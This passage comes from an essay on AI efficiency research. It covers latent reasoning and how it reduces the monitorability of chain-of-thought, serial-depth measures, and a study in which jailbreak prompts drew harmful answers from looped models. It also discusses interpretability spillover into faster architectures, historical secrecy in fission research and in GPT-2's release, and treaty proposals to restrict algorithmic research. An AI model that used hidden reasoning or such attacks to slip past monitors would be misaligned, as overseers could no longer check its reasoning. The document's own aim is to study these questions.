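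With only 150 million weights, BDH-CQ solved 29.5% of 400 puzzles within two attempts each. It took about 0.85 seconds per puzzle on an Nvidia H200 chip, which comes to $0.0007 at $3 an hour. The OpenAI model in the comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna at its low reasoning setting, solved 34.2% at a listed cost of $0.04 per puzzle, 57 times as much. Luna at that setting is far from OpenAI's strongest model. OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80%, which lowers the ratio to 11, or about 10 per puzzle solved.

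The comparison favors BDH-CQ in two ways. Pathway's cost figure includes only chip rental, while Luna's is based on the price OpenAI charges customers. Luna is also a general model that can write software and answer questions, whereas Pathway trained BDH-CQ on puzzles of this kind. A specialized model can be very cheap whether or not it reasons in words, so the 11-fold difference doesn't measure how much latent reasoning saves.

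The score is sound, since outside evaluators reproduced it without access to the weights. Engdahl and colleagues also tested where the model fails. It could sort up to five bars by height almost perfectly, but when the examples showed at most four bars, it sorted eight correctly in only one of 24 cases. Tests like these measure what a model can do but don't explain how it does it. The paper does not study whether anyone can read the workspace, and Pathway keeps the exact design secret.

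### How much thinking fits between readable steps

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a way to compare designs before anyone trains them. They count the longest chain of calculations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can carry out without passing through readable text. For an ordinary transformer, this depth is roughly

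L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers each layer handles per token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and each logarithm is rounded up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds, and adding sixteen takes only four.

A model with 60 layers and a width of 4,096, processing a text of 262,144 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (48 + 18 + 17) = 4,980. Doubling the width makes the model about four times as large but raises the depth by only 5%. If the original model used Coconut's method to reason through 1,000 hidden steps, its depth would be almost five million.

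Scaling up an existing design adds little sequential computation that people can't read, but some design changes add a lot. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that passes its internal state from each token to the next as it generates text, without extra forward passes. The model still writes words, but they no longer have to contain all the information it needs later.

Looped transformers are an intermediate case. They run the same layers several times before producing each token, so they get more depth from the same number of weights. Four loops would raise the depth in the example to about 20,000. But a 60-layer model looped twice is no deeper than an ordinary 120-layer model, so the number of loops matters more than whether the model loops at all.

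Kahn reports that OpenAI used looping, a technique that can reduce the computing each prompt needs, in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited it to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, but say the cause is unclear. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

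Factors other than architecture also affect how hard a model is to understand. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, are also better at reasoning without writing anything down. Some architectural changes also improve this ability. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

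Perplexity falls both when a developer adds compute and when methods improve, so the loss of readable reasoning comes from greater capability, however the developer achieves it. A company should expect some of this loss if it uses an efficiency gain to build a better model, but probably not if it uses the gain to build an equally capable model for less money.

### What researchers can read in hidden reasoning

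Hidden steps can sometimes be read. Every language model uses a table to turn its last list of numbers into scores for the tokens in its vocabulary. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied this table to each hidden step and looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens. One problem asked how long a girl takes to solve three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens at successive steps included 30, 40 and 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

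When the models answered correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete correct solution in the hidden steps 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. For these figures, the search could use the starting numbers from the question, because most of the models stored their intermediate results but not the numbers that went into them. When they searched for solutions taken from other problems, they found them only 2% to 8% of the time, so the method did not find just any solution they searched for.

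In practice, nobody knows the correct solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also had a program propose the calculation behind each hidden step, change a number in the question, and check whether the step changed as predicted. When the smaller Coconut model answered correctly, every step passed all three of these checks 67% of the time and at least one of the three 93% of the time. Moving to the larger model lowered Coconut's success rate by up to 49 percentage points but barely changed CODI's.

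These models may be unusually easy to interpret. They learned hidden reasoning by compressing solutions written in steps, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model might not work in steps if it learned hidden reasoning from the start of pretraining. The models are also small, and the larger of the two has only about a billion weights.

Reading a number in a hidden step also doesn't prove that the model used it. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a comparison model that had extra tokens in place of hidden steps and never fed its internal numbers back in. The intermediate results appeared in this model too, and more often than in CODI. Deleting the hidden steps cut Coconut's arithmetic score from 35.7% to 7.7%, so the steps mattered there. Deleting them made almost no difference on a puzzle about connected facts, although earlier researchers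 had seen signs of a search through the possible answers.

Aswal and colleagues conclude that hidden steps should count as computation, not as an explanation of it, until an experiment shows what they do. Written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how a model reached its answer either, but people can read it without special tools and notice when something looks wrong.

Design can make hidden reasoning easier to read. The model in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) comes with a decoder that turns its hidden steps back into text. The decoded text contained every expected intermediate result in order on about half of the questions, a higher share than for any of the designs compared. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) tested models with up to eight billion weights and reports that adjusting hidden steps along directions the researchers had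 identified improved the models' reasoning. This is better evidence than decoding alone because the researchers changed the steps and observed the effect.

The most encouraging result comes from a larger model, Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together, usually 12 to 16 times. An ordinary model would need 256 passes to write as much, though each pass takes less computation. Between revisions, DiffusionGemma passes along its current draft and a list of numbers for each position. If those numbers are treated as unreadable, its depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model it is based on.

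Engels and colleagues found that they could replace the numbers with the eight most likely tokens at each position without lowering the model's test scores. The most likely of these tokens were mostly guesses at the final text. If the numbers count as readable on that basis, the depth is only 1.1 times Gemma 4's. DiffusionGemma's output was also about as informative to monitors as Gemma 4's.

The process is still harder to follow, because a later word can influence an earlier one and any word can change at each revision. Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on how this model was built and trained. A similar model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning might be much more opaque.

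### Whether safety training carries over

AI companies developed today's safety training on ordinary transformers, and it might work less well on a new design. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reported good early results for Ouro, a family of small looped models that gave fewer harmful answers as the number of loops increased. After four loops, the two versions trained for reasoning gave harmful answers 0.9% and 0.3% of the time, against 0.9% for a comparable ordinary model.

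Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, ran a harder test on the same family. They used prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and read the model's answer after each of its four loops. Averaged over all the loops and attacks, the smaller model gave a harmful answer 50% of the time. The best standard safety training reduced that to 21%. For the larger model, the rate fell only from 66% to 44%. With most standard methods, the smaller model was fairly safe after two loops but much less safe after three or four.

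All the loops share the same weights, so training that corrects one loop also changes the others. Wang and colleagues gave the later loops their own adjustable numbers, totaling about 0.02% of the model, and penalized answers that became less safe from one loop to the next. Harmful answers fell to 5% for the smaller model and 10% for the larger one, and general ability improved slightly.

This directly tests whether standard methods work on a new architecture, and they worked only partly until somebody adapted them. But every model in the test was looped, so the results don't show how much of the problem came from looping. An ordinary model of the same size might also have resisted these attacks poorly.

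Neither study covers the case that matters most for AI that redesigns AI, where the redesign starts from a model that already has safety training and moves its abilities into a different architecture. Someone would then have to check whether the good behavior had moved too. No one seems to have tested this directly.

A model can also behave more safely than another even though its reasoning is harder to read. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, but its reasoning is harder to monitor. Its developers therefore have to rely more on observing its behavior and have less evidence of the reasons for it.

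### Designs that people could prove correct

Efficiency could also make AI easier to understand. When a short program can replace part of a network, as with modular addition, people can read the program.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this conversion for small networks that read their input one item at a time and keep a running memory. Their method tries to represent the memory as a few whole numbers or bits. It then lists how each input changes them, searches for a short formula that fits the list, and writes that formula as Python code. The method solved 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write the programs directly, but it failed 13 of the tasks that the method solved.

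People can check such a program more thoroughly than they can test the original network. For example, suppose a network adds two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time from the right. It only has to remember whether to carry a 1. There is either a carry or not, and there are four possible pairs of digits, which makes eight cases. Anyone who checks that the program handles all eight correctly has proved that it can add numbers of any length. Testing the original network could never prove this, because there would always be a longer number to try.

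A proof that a program is correct doesn't require people to follow the whole program, since a computer can check the proof line by line. But people do have to state exactly what the program should do. That is easy for addition and sorting, but most of a language model's work has no exact specification.

Succeeding on half of 62 small tasks is also much easier than explaining a frontier model. Later work has moved toward transformers, and *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies the approach to attention. Even a complete account of attention would not explain the layers between the attention steps, which hold much of a model's knowledge.

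A mixed design is more likely than one made entirely of code. Code would make the exact parts of such a system easier to check, but it wouldn't help much with the rest. An engineer can read the code layers that doubleAI's agent adds to networks, but the network still determines how much it relies on each one. If a program keeps learning, the facts it picks up may be as hard to read as weights, according to the essay on glass box learners.

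### What efficiency itself changes

Whether a more efficient model is harder to understand depends mostly on where the saving comes from:

| Source of the saving | Example | Likely effect on understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Better training rule | Muon | Little, for a model of the same ability |
| Smaller model trained on more data | Chinchilla | Little, or slightly less hidden depth if it has fewer layers |
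| Same layers used repeatedly | Ouro | Depends on the number of loops |
| Hidden steps in place of written ones | Coconut, CODI, BDH-CQ | Removes the readable text, though tools may recover part of it |
| Program in place of part of a network | Michaud and colleagues' method | Easier to read, and in some cases to prove correct |

The top two rows include the kinds of improvement that have produced much of the past savings in training compute, and neither makes a model's reasoning unreadable. Latent reasoning mainly reduces the cost of running a model. A small group that wanted to train a capable model cheaply would therefore not have to give up readable text.

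Lermen's concern is better founded for AI systems that look for ways to cut running costs. Every written step requires a pass through the network, so a search that rewards only low running costs and high scores creates an incentive to remove the text. In the small models tested so far, removing it often lowered accuracy, which weakens that incentive, but better latent designs would strengthen it. The loss of readable text would then result from what the search rewards, and developers could reward readable designs as well.

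## Case histories of research withheld or published

If, as premise 5 holds, nobody can withdraw a method after it is published, researchers who find a dangerous one have to decide before publishing whether to withhold it. Physicists and AI developers have both withheld research, though no law required it. Other researchers have published a finding to improve understanding of AI, and colleagues then used it to build faster models.

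### From induction heads to Hyena

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Anthropic, 2022) presented evidence that much of a transformer's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it comes from induction heads. These are pairs of attention units in different layers that work together to continue a pattern. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", one unit labels each word with the word before it, so "sat" carries the label "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the other unit finds the word with that label, "sat", and makes it more likely to come next.

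Attention is good at this because it compares every token with every earlier one, but that takes a lot of computation. A text of 65,536 tokens is 32 times as long as one of 2,048 and needs about 1,000 times as many comparisons. State space models, another kind of network, keep a running memory of fixed size instead, and training them on the longer text takes only about 47 times as much computation. But they were worse than attention at language, and nobody was sure why.

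*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) looked for the reason with two small tests based on the work on induction heads. In the first, the model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the text. In the second, it reads a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". Attention scored 100% on both. Two existing state space models scored 36% and 7% on the first test and did better, but not perfectly, on the second.

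Fu and colleagues then designed a layer, H3, to supply what was missing. It can handle the list of pairs as follows:

1. A short-term memory holds the tokens that have just gone by. When the layer reads "2", this memory shows that the previous token was "a".
2. The layer multiplies the two signals, which lets the "2" into a long-term memory because it came after "a".
3. The long-term memory keeps the "2" while the other pairs go by.
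4. When "a" appears again, a second multiplication lets the "2" out as the answer.

H3 scored almost perfectly on both tests. A language model with about 125 million weights that used H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0 (lower is better), compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.9 for an earlier state space model. A hybrid that kept two attention layers reached 19.6, and larger hybrids could generate text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

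Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) published *Hyena Hierarchy*, which generalized H3's alternation of memory and multiplication to any number of steps. They used recall and induction tests, which they describe as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", to work out which properties of attention a replacement needed. With 335 million weights, their Hyena model matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% less training compute. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its layers ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimized version of attention.

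This is a clear case of capability spillover, in which others use research done for safety or understanding to make models more capable. It happened quickly, with H3 appearing within a year of the work on induction heads. But a 20% saving is only a 1.25-fold gain in efficiency, which the field achieves every eleven weeks if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year.

The interpretability research also deserves only part of the credit. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers had used recall tests for decades before anyone described an induction head. The interpretability research gave a reason to think these tests mattered for language.

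### What became of the two designs

Arora and colleagues trained 17 models on the same data and found that H3, Hyena and similar designs still performed worse than attention. With about 360 million weights, Hyena's perplexity was 10.07 and the transformer's was 9.44. Poli and colleagues had reported a tie at nearly the same size. The results probably differ in part because Arora and colleagues compared Hyena with a more modern transformer.

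On average, 82% of the gap came from recall, the ability H3's designers had tried to supply. A transformer with 70 million weights recalled earlier phrases better than a Hyena model 20 times its size. The small tests had been too easy. They required one recall per text, from a vocabulary of a few dozen tokens, whereas ordinary writing requires many recalls at varying distances. Hyena's filters are the same for every text, so they can't adjust to those distances as attention does. Adding a little attention in the right places closed nearly all the gap.

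Hyena is now used mainly in biology. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, StripedHyena 2, which mixes several kinds of Hyena layer with some attention. The Evo 2 models, which learn from DNA sequences, use this design. At 40 billion weights, the design trains 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as an optimized transformer. The paper also explains why earlier hybrids did not replace the transformer. The layers in those hybrids saved time only on very long texts, where their recall was worst, and were usually slower on the shorter texts that make up most pretraining.

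Even in genomics, researchers are still testing the design against transformers. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) compared models of both kinds with a billion weights. The pure transformers kept failing partway through training until the researchers cut the learning rate tenfold, which shows that an apparent gain in efficiency can depend on how well researchers have tuned the older design.

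H3 may have had more influence through Mamba, a state space model that builds on it. Mamba's designers also used an induction test. *Mamba* (2023) reports that the model solved the test perfectly because it can choose what to remember, and that it scored 99.8% on a related copying task, on which Hyena layers scored about 30%. Large models now use its successor, Mamba-2. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mostly from Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with only a few attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the largest has 550 billion weights and produces text five times as fast as other leading open models of similar accuracy.

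Other parts of that model also contribute to its speed, and the efficiency gain is in running it, not in training it. Nobody knows how much of the gain is due to induction heads. Still, an assessment of the spillover at the end of 2023, when H3 and Hyena seemed to have fallen just short, would have missed its most important descendant.

### The debate over interpretability

Soon after Hyena appeared, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that interpretability researchers should not go on publishing all their work indefinitely. He supported the research and thought it was not yet close to findings that would greatly improve AI. He also thought the field needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But he expected that progress towards understanding AI well enough to make it safe would also produce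 serious gains in capability, and that the field would have to start keeping its research private before it reached them.

Soares wanted a network of people at different organizations who would share findings freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He conceded that this would slow research and that he had no good solution. He considered it much more important to stop publishing work aimed directly at capabilities. That includes most efficiency research, which offers little safety for the risk.

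Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who work on AI safety, proposed in April 2023 that researchers decide case by case how widely to share a finding. Researchers would compare how much the finding would help make AI safe with how much it would help make AI more capable. They would publish widely if it had little potential to increase capability. If the potential was high, they would first show the work to a few trusted people and organizations, and decide with them how much further to share it.

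Hobbhahn and Chan saw two difficulties with this. The findings that help safety most are also likely to help capability most, because both depend on understanding the network. And a few decisions will probably account for most of the harm or benefit, so a researcher who has safely published five minor results has learned little about whether to publish a major one.

Induction heads show how hard it is to apply the test for withholding research. The original finding described how existing models copy text and contained no design for a new one. A trusted reviewer would most likely have approved it. That would have been reasonable, because the finding has helped a great deal of later interpretability research. To see the risk, the reviewer would have had to foresee that someone else would turn the description into a test for models, use it to design a layer, and improve that layer for several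 years.

Others thought the danger was small. One commenter on Soares's post knew of only two papers in which interpretability had improved language models, both from the same laboratory. Most progress had come from people trying changes to a design and keeping what worked. But the commenter had also heard a reason to expect this to change. As models grow, each trial costs more, so companies have more reason to study the models they already have for ideas. They would have even more reason if AI systems could do this for themselves, as in the scenario of an AI rewriting itself as code.

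Another commenter argued that Soares had underestimated the harm of secrecy by imagining that one big insight would solve interpretability. The commenter said that the field needs good tools, and that tools become good when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. They would rather have capabilities arrive six months earlier, with everyone able to look inside their models, than have the extra six months without such tools. Whether that is better depends on how dangerous the capabilities are and whether the tools work, but a closed network would certainly have fewer people to improve the tools.

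Neel Nanda, who had found that a network trained to do modular addition uses trigonometry, thought that researchers should worry more about what to study than about what to publish. He reasoned that if publishing a result would do net harm, they should probably have worked on something else. This advice is easier to follow in efficiency research, where people usually know they are trying to make models more capable, than in interpretability, where they may learn only afterward that their work has that effect.

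### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium atoms break apart when neutrons strike them, and they published the result within weeks. If each breaking atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons could break further atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build one. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists keep any findings about such a reaction to themselves.

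In March 1939, groups in New York and Paris both found that uranium fission releases neutrons. The New York physicists, who included Enrico Fermi, sent their papers to *Physical Review* to establish the date of their discovery but asked the journal not to print them yet. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results. Joliot-Curie replied that Leo Szilard's proposal to withhold such work was reasonable but had come too late, because American newspapers had already reported similar work. The New York papers appeared in April, after a delay of about a month.

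On April 22 the Paris group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons for each atom split. Two days later the German chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to their country's war ministry about the possibility of nuclear explosives. One group's refusal had ended the agreement, which probably would not have kept the secret for long anyway. Several laboratories had the equipment to look for the neutrons, and Hahn and Strassmann's paper had given them all the same reason to do so.

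The second attempt to withhold nuclear research was much more successful. In 1940, Fermi and Szilard's group agreed not to publish its measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. That year, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. The committee had no legal power, but authors and editors cooperated. Papers on the discovery of plutonium, submitted in early 1941, did not appear until 1946.

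By then, official secrecy had long since replaced the voluntary system. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the United States classifies information about nuclear weapon design by default under a 1954 law.

Scientists in other countries found some of the withheld results but not others. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for bombs, which American physicists had also realized and kept quiet. But when Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg in early 1941, he concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Publishing the American measurement might have corrected Bothe's mistake, but it might also have made little difference, since very pure graphite was expensive and the German government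 gave its project far fewer resources than the American one had.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred from their silence that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

Most of the scientists were the same in 1939 and 1940, so their attitude to openness can't fully explain why the two attempts had different results. Europe was at war by the second attempt, and the Paris group had also stopped publishing such findings. The field was also small, and a few journals printed most of its important papers. AI research has no such bottleneck, because anyone can post a paper or program online in minutes.

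### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company worried that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. It called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) traces the term "responsible disclosure" to computer security. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

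OpenAI held back the weights of the larger GPT-2 models, the training data and the training code. It cited safety, though some critics suspected a bid for publicity. It still published a paper on how GPT-2 worked, so anyone with enough money and skill could try to build another one.

In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University replicated the full version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld. They wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily copy the model and that partial secrecy was therefore pointless. Their work was easier because they could adapt the public code for Grover, a model that a University of Washington team had built to generate fake news so that researchers could study it.

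Shevlane and Dafoe think the copying proves less than the students believed. A government that runs disinformation campaigns might do the same, but many would-be wrongdoers have less skill and less access to computers, and the delay may well have stopped them for a while. The students also worked from OpenAI's paper, which is much easier than coming up with the idea, so their success is weak evidence of how long a wholly unpublished method would have stayed secret.

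The outcome doesn't settle whether delaying GPT-2's release was worthwhile. When OpenAI released the largest model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That may be because the delay helped or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. People's opinions about the danger changed faster than their opinions about openness. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticized OpenAI by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team later published one, he accepted that there were dangers and argued that they were a reason to publish.

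### Google DeepMind, 2025

Commercial secrecy has gone further. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers about generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers altogether.

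Google DeepMind withheld research mainly to keep useful ideas from competitors. Google had published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI had used it to build ChatGPT. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said. Former researchers also said that DeepMind had held back research showing that Google's models performed poorly and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

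Outsiders cannot tell whether others have found the withheld methods, because nobody has published a list of them. Rival laboratories seem likely to have found many of them independently, since they work on the same problems with similar hardware. Google DeepMind also still publishes a good deal, including an account of AlphaEvolve that came out a month after the newspaper's report.

Other companies have also become less open about their research. Frontier laboratories no longer report how many weights their models have, according to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that companies contribute to a smaller share of papers at five AI conferences than they did at the peak between 2018 and 2021. Its data end in 2024, so the decline began before Google DeepMind's new rules.

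A company can keep a secret more reliably than a research field can, because it employs the people who know the secret and loses money if they talk. Commercial secrecy therefore keeps efficient AI methods from small groups, much as secrecy for safety reasons would.

But a company that withholds research to beat its rivals makes different choices from one that does so to prevent harm. It will use a dangerous method in its own products and publish a harmless one only if rivals can't profit from it. It will hide a flaw in its model that safety researchers would want to know about, and publish a dangerous method if that brings in customers or attracts staff. The public might lose useful research as a result. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the chief executive, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, doubted that Google would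 release something like AlphaFold as readily under the new rules.

### When publication helps defenders

People who argue for publishing dangerous research often appeal to computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker, waits for a fix and then tells everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this tends to work because attackers may well find the flaw by themselves, programmers can often repair it within weeks, and automatic updates carry the repair to millions of computers.

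Some published research is hard to defend against. In 2003 a computer scientist published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand. Uranium enrichment is a clearer example. Publishing research on it in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities, but not much better at protecting their own.

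Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI research is often less like a software flaw than its defenders assume. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software update can fix. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but someone would have to run it on ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

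In this account, a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. The idea itself therefore helps strong researchers who hadn't thought of it, while the code helps weaker ones and the trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts numbers on part of this argument. The paper is about the release of models, but the reasoning applies to methods too. If a group finds a substitute for the withheld item at a steady average rate *λ* per year, the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is

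e^(−*λt*)

In Commey's baseline, which is assumed rather than measured, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a withheld capability, and scattered defenders take about 1.43. After one year of secrecy, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack it, so secrecy would be holding back a larger share of the defenders. But it would also be holding back nearly all the casual criminals, who have no other way to get the capability, and their numbers might matter more.

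A delay can also give chosen defenders a head start if they finish preparing before it ends and before attackers find a substitute. Suppose the delay is six months, as at Google DeepMind, and preparation also takes six months on average. If attackers find substitutes at Commey's rate, and preparation times vary in the same random way, the defenders would succeed about 52% of the time.

### Whether efficiency methods fit

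Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is about knowledge with a particular harmful use, and a training method has none. Still, most of their considerations carry over:

| Consideration | Flaw in a program | More efficient way to train AI |
|---|---|---|
| Would others find it anyway? | Often | Large laboratories probably would, small groups less often |
| What does it take to use it? | Sometimes only a ready-made attack program | Chips, data and skill, though less of each than before |
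| Is there a fix? | Usually, within weeks | No, only preparation for the models it makes possible |
| How does the fix spread? | Automatic updates | Hospitals, software makers and governments each have to prepare |

By this comparison, publishing an efficiency method helps defenders less than publishing a software flaw. Cheaper models still help defenders, though more in computer security than in biology.

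How much harm publication could do depends on who gains the ability to train a dangerous model. Suppose such a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and somebody finds a method that needs a tenth as much. Training the model in a year now takes about 330 H100s running at full speed, instead of about 3,300. A hobbyist still can't train it and the largest companies already could, so the method matters most to groups with a few hundred chips, of which there are many. If the method works well only at very large scale, like most of the past gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, publication mainly helps big companies that might soon have found it themselves.

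The brain-like design that Byrnes expects would be a much worse case. Shevlane and Dafoe describe knowledge that only a handful of the world's best scientists could produce, so nearly everyone else who could use it would need it to be published. If a training method were that hard to discover but could run on ten chips, secrecy would keep it from tens of thousands of possible builders. That secrecy would also be hard to maintain, because people who tinker with toy models usually post their results online.

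Researchers often reason that withholding a result is pointless because someone else will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because everyone in the field could make it. They suggest that a researcher instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question helps a researcher choose a norm, but it doesn't make others follow the norm, as Szilard found in 1939. AI agents that can do research would make the problem harder, because each group running them might make the same discovery.

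A researcher can also publish the size of a gain without the method behind it. Officials who set a compute threshold need to know that training now takes a tenth of the compute, but not how. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a similar voluntary scheme for safety research, with four levels of disclosure that separate the evidence for a claim from material that would increase capability. For an efficiency method, though, even the evidence is useful to competitors. A laboratory that learns of a tenfold saving knows that the search for the method is worth funding. Flyorov drew a similar conclusion about fission research when papers on it stopped appearing in American journals.

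## Proposals to limit research on more efficient algorithms

Voluntary secrecy works only while every researcher who makes a dangerous discovery chooses to keep quiet. Three recent proposals would rely on rules or formal commitments instead. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an international agreement that would forbid much of the research on better AI methods. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, released *Plan A*, which would have companies publish nearly all their research while governments slowed the discovery of new methods. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that companies agree on limits for their models, based partly on pretraining loss.

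| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A | Limit on pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and research on better methods | Discovery of new algorithms, through rules for large data centers | How well a model may predict text before post-training |
| Who enforces it | A coalition led by the US and China | Each government regulates its own companies, and the others verify | The companies themselves |
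| How breaches come to light | Chip inspections, interviews, whistleblowers and spying | Public research records and data center inspections | Companies' loss figures, with auditors if companies accept them |
| Main cost | Less freedom to do research, and no more capable general models, perhaps for decades | Companies' trade secrets and much of the US lead over China | Slower progress for companies that take part |

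### What MIRI's agreement would forbid

The agreement would limit each training run to 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than developers used for some open models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another at that scale.

The agreement would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they could do 10²² operations in about a week, enough to need approval under the agreement. Reaching 10²⁴ would take them two years.

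A two-year margin is comfortable only if training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for training falls threefold each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years to keep the same margin. A new paradigm could remove the margin at once, and Scher and colleagues expect designs outside deep learning to need far less compute than today's. Byrnes thinks ten H100s would be enough to train a brain-like AI, and anyone could legally own that many without monitoring.

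They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, although they call this "controversial and normally a bad idea". If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, part of a related draft treaty on the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, sets out what such a restriction could cover:

1. Better methods for creating frontier models, if they make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
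2. Methods for training across scattered computers or on consumer hardware
3. AI paradigms other than machine learning
4. Advances in manufacturing AI chips
5. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The first category would include the Muon optimizer, and also the kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up to save 1% of Gemini's training time.

Under one proposal, an international agency would classify all research on more efficient algorithms as either Controlled or Banned. Researchers could continue Controlled work, but their government would have to monitor it and let the agency review it. Governments would have to prevent Banned work and prohibit anyone from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

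Article VIII would let the agency decide which projects belong in which class and revise those decisions as AI changed. A fixed definition would soon be out of date. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that AlphaGo, a leading system in 2016, doesn't fit the sequence of pretraining and post-training that developers use now. But if the agency can reclassify projects, researchers can't be sure they will be allowed to finish what they start.

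The discoveries that led to Hyena show roughly where the line between legal and banned research might fall. Anthropic's work on induction heads explained existing models without improving them, so it would probably have stayed legal. H3 and Hyena were new ways of building language models, and the agency could have banned both. A ban would stop most people from turning a finding into a design, but someone working at home could still read the induction heads paper and have the same idea.

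### Watching the researchers

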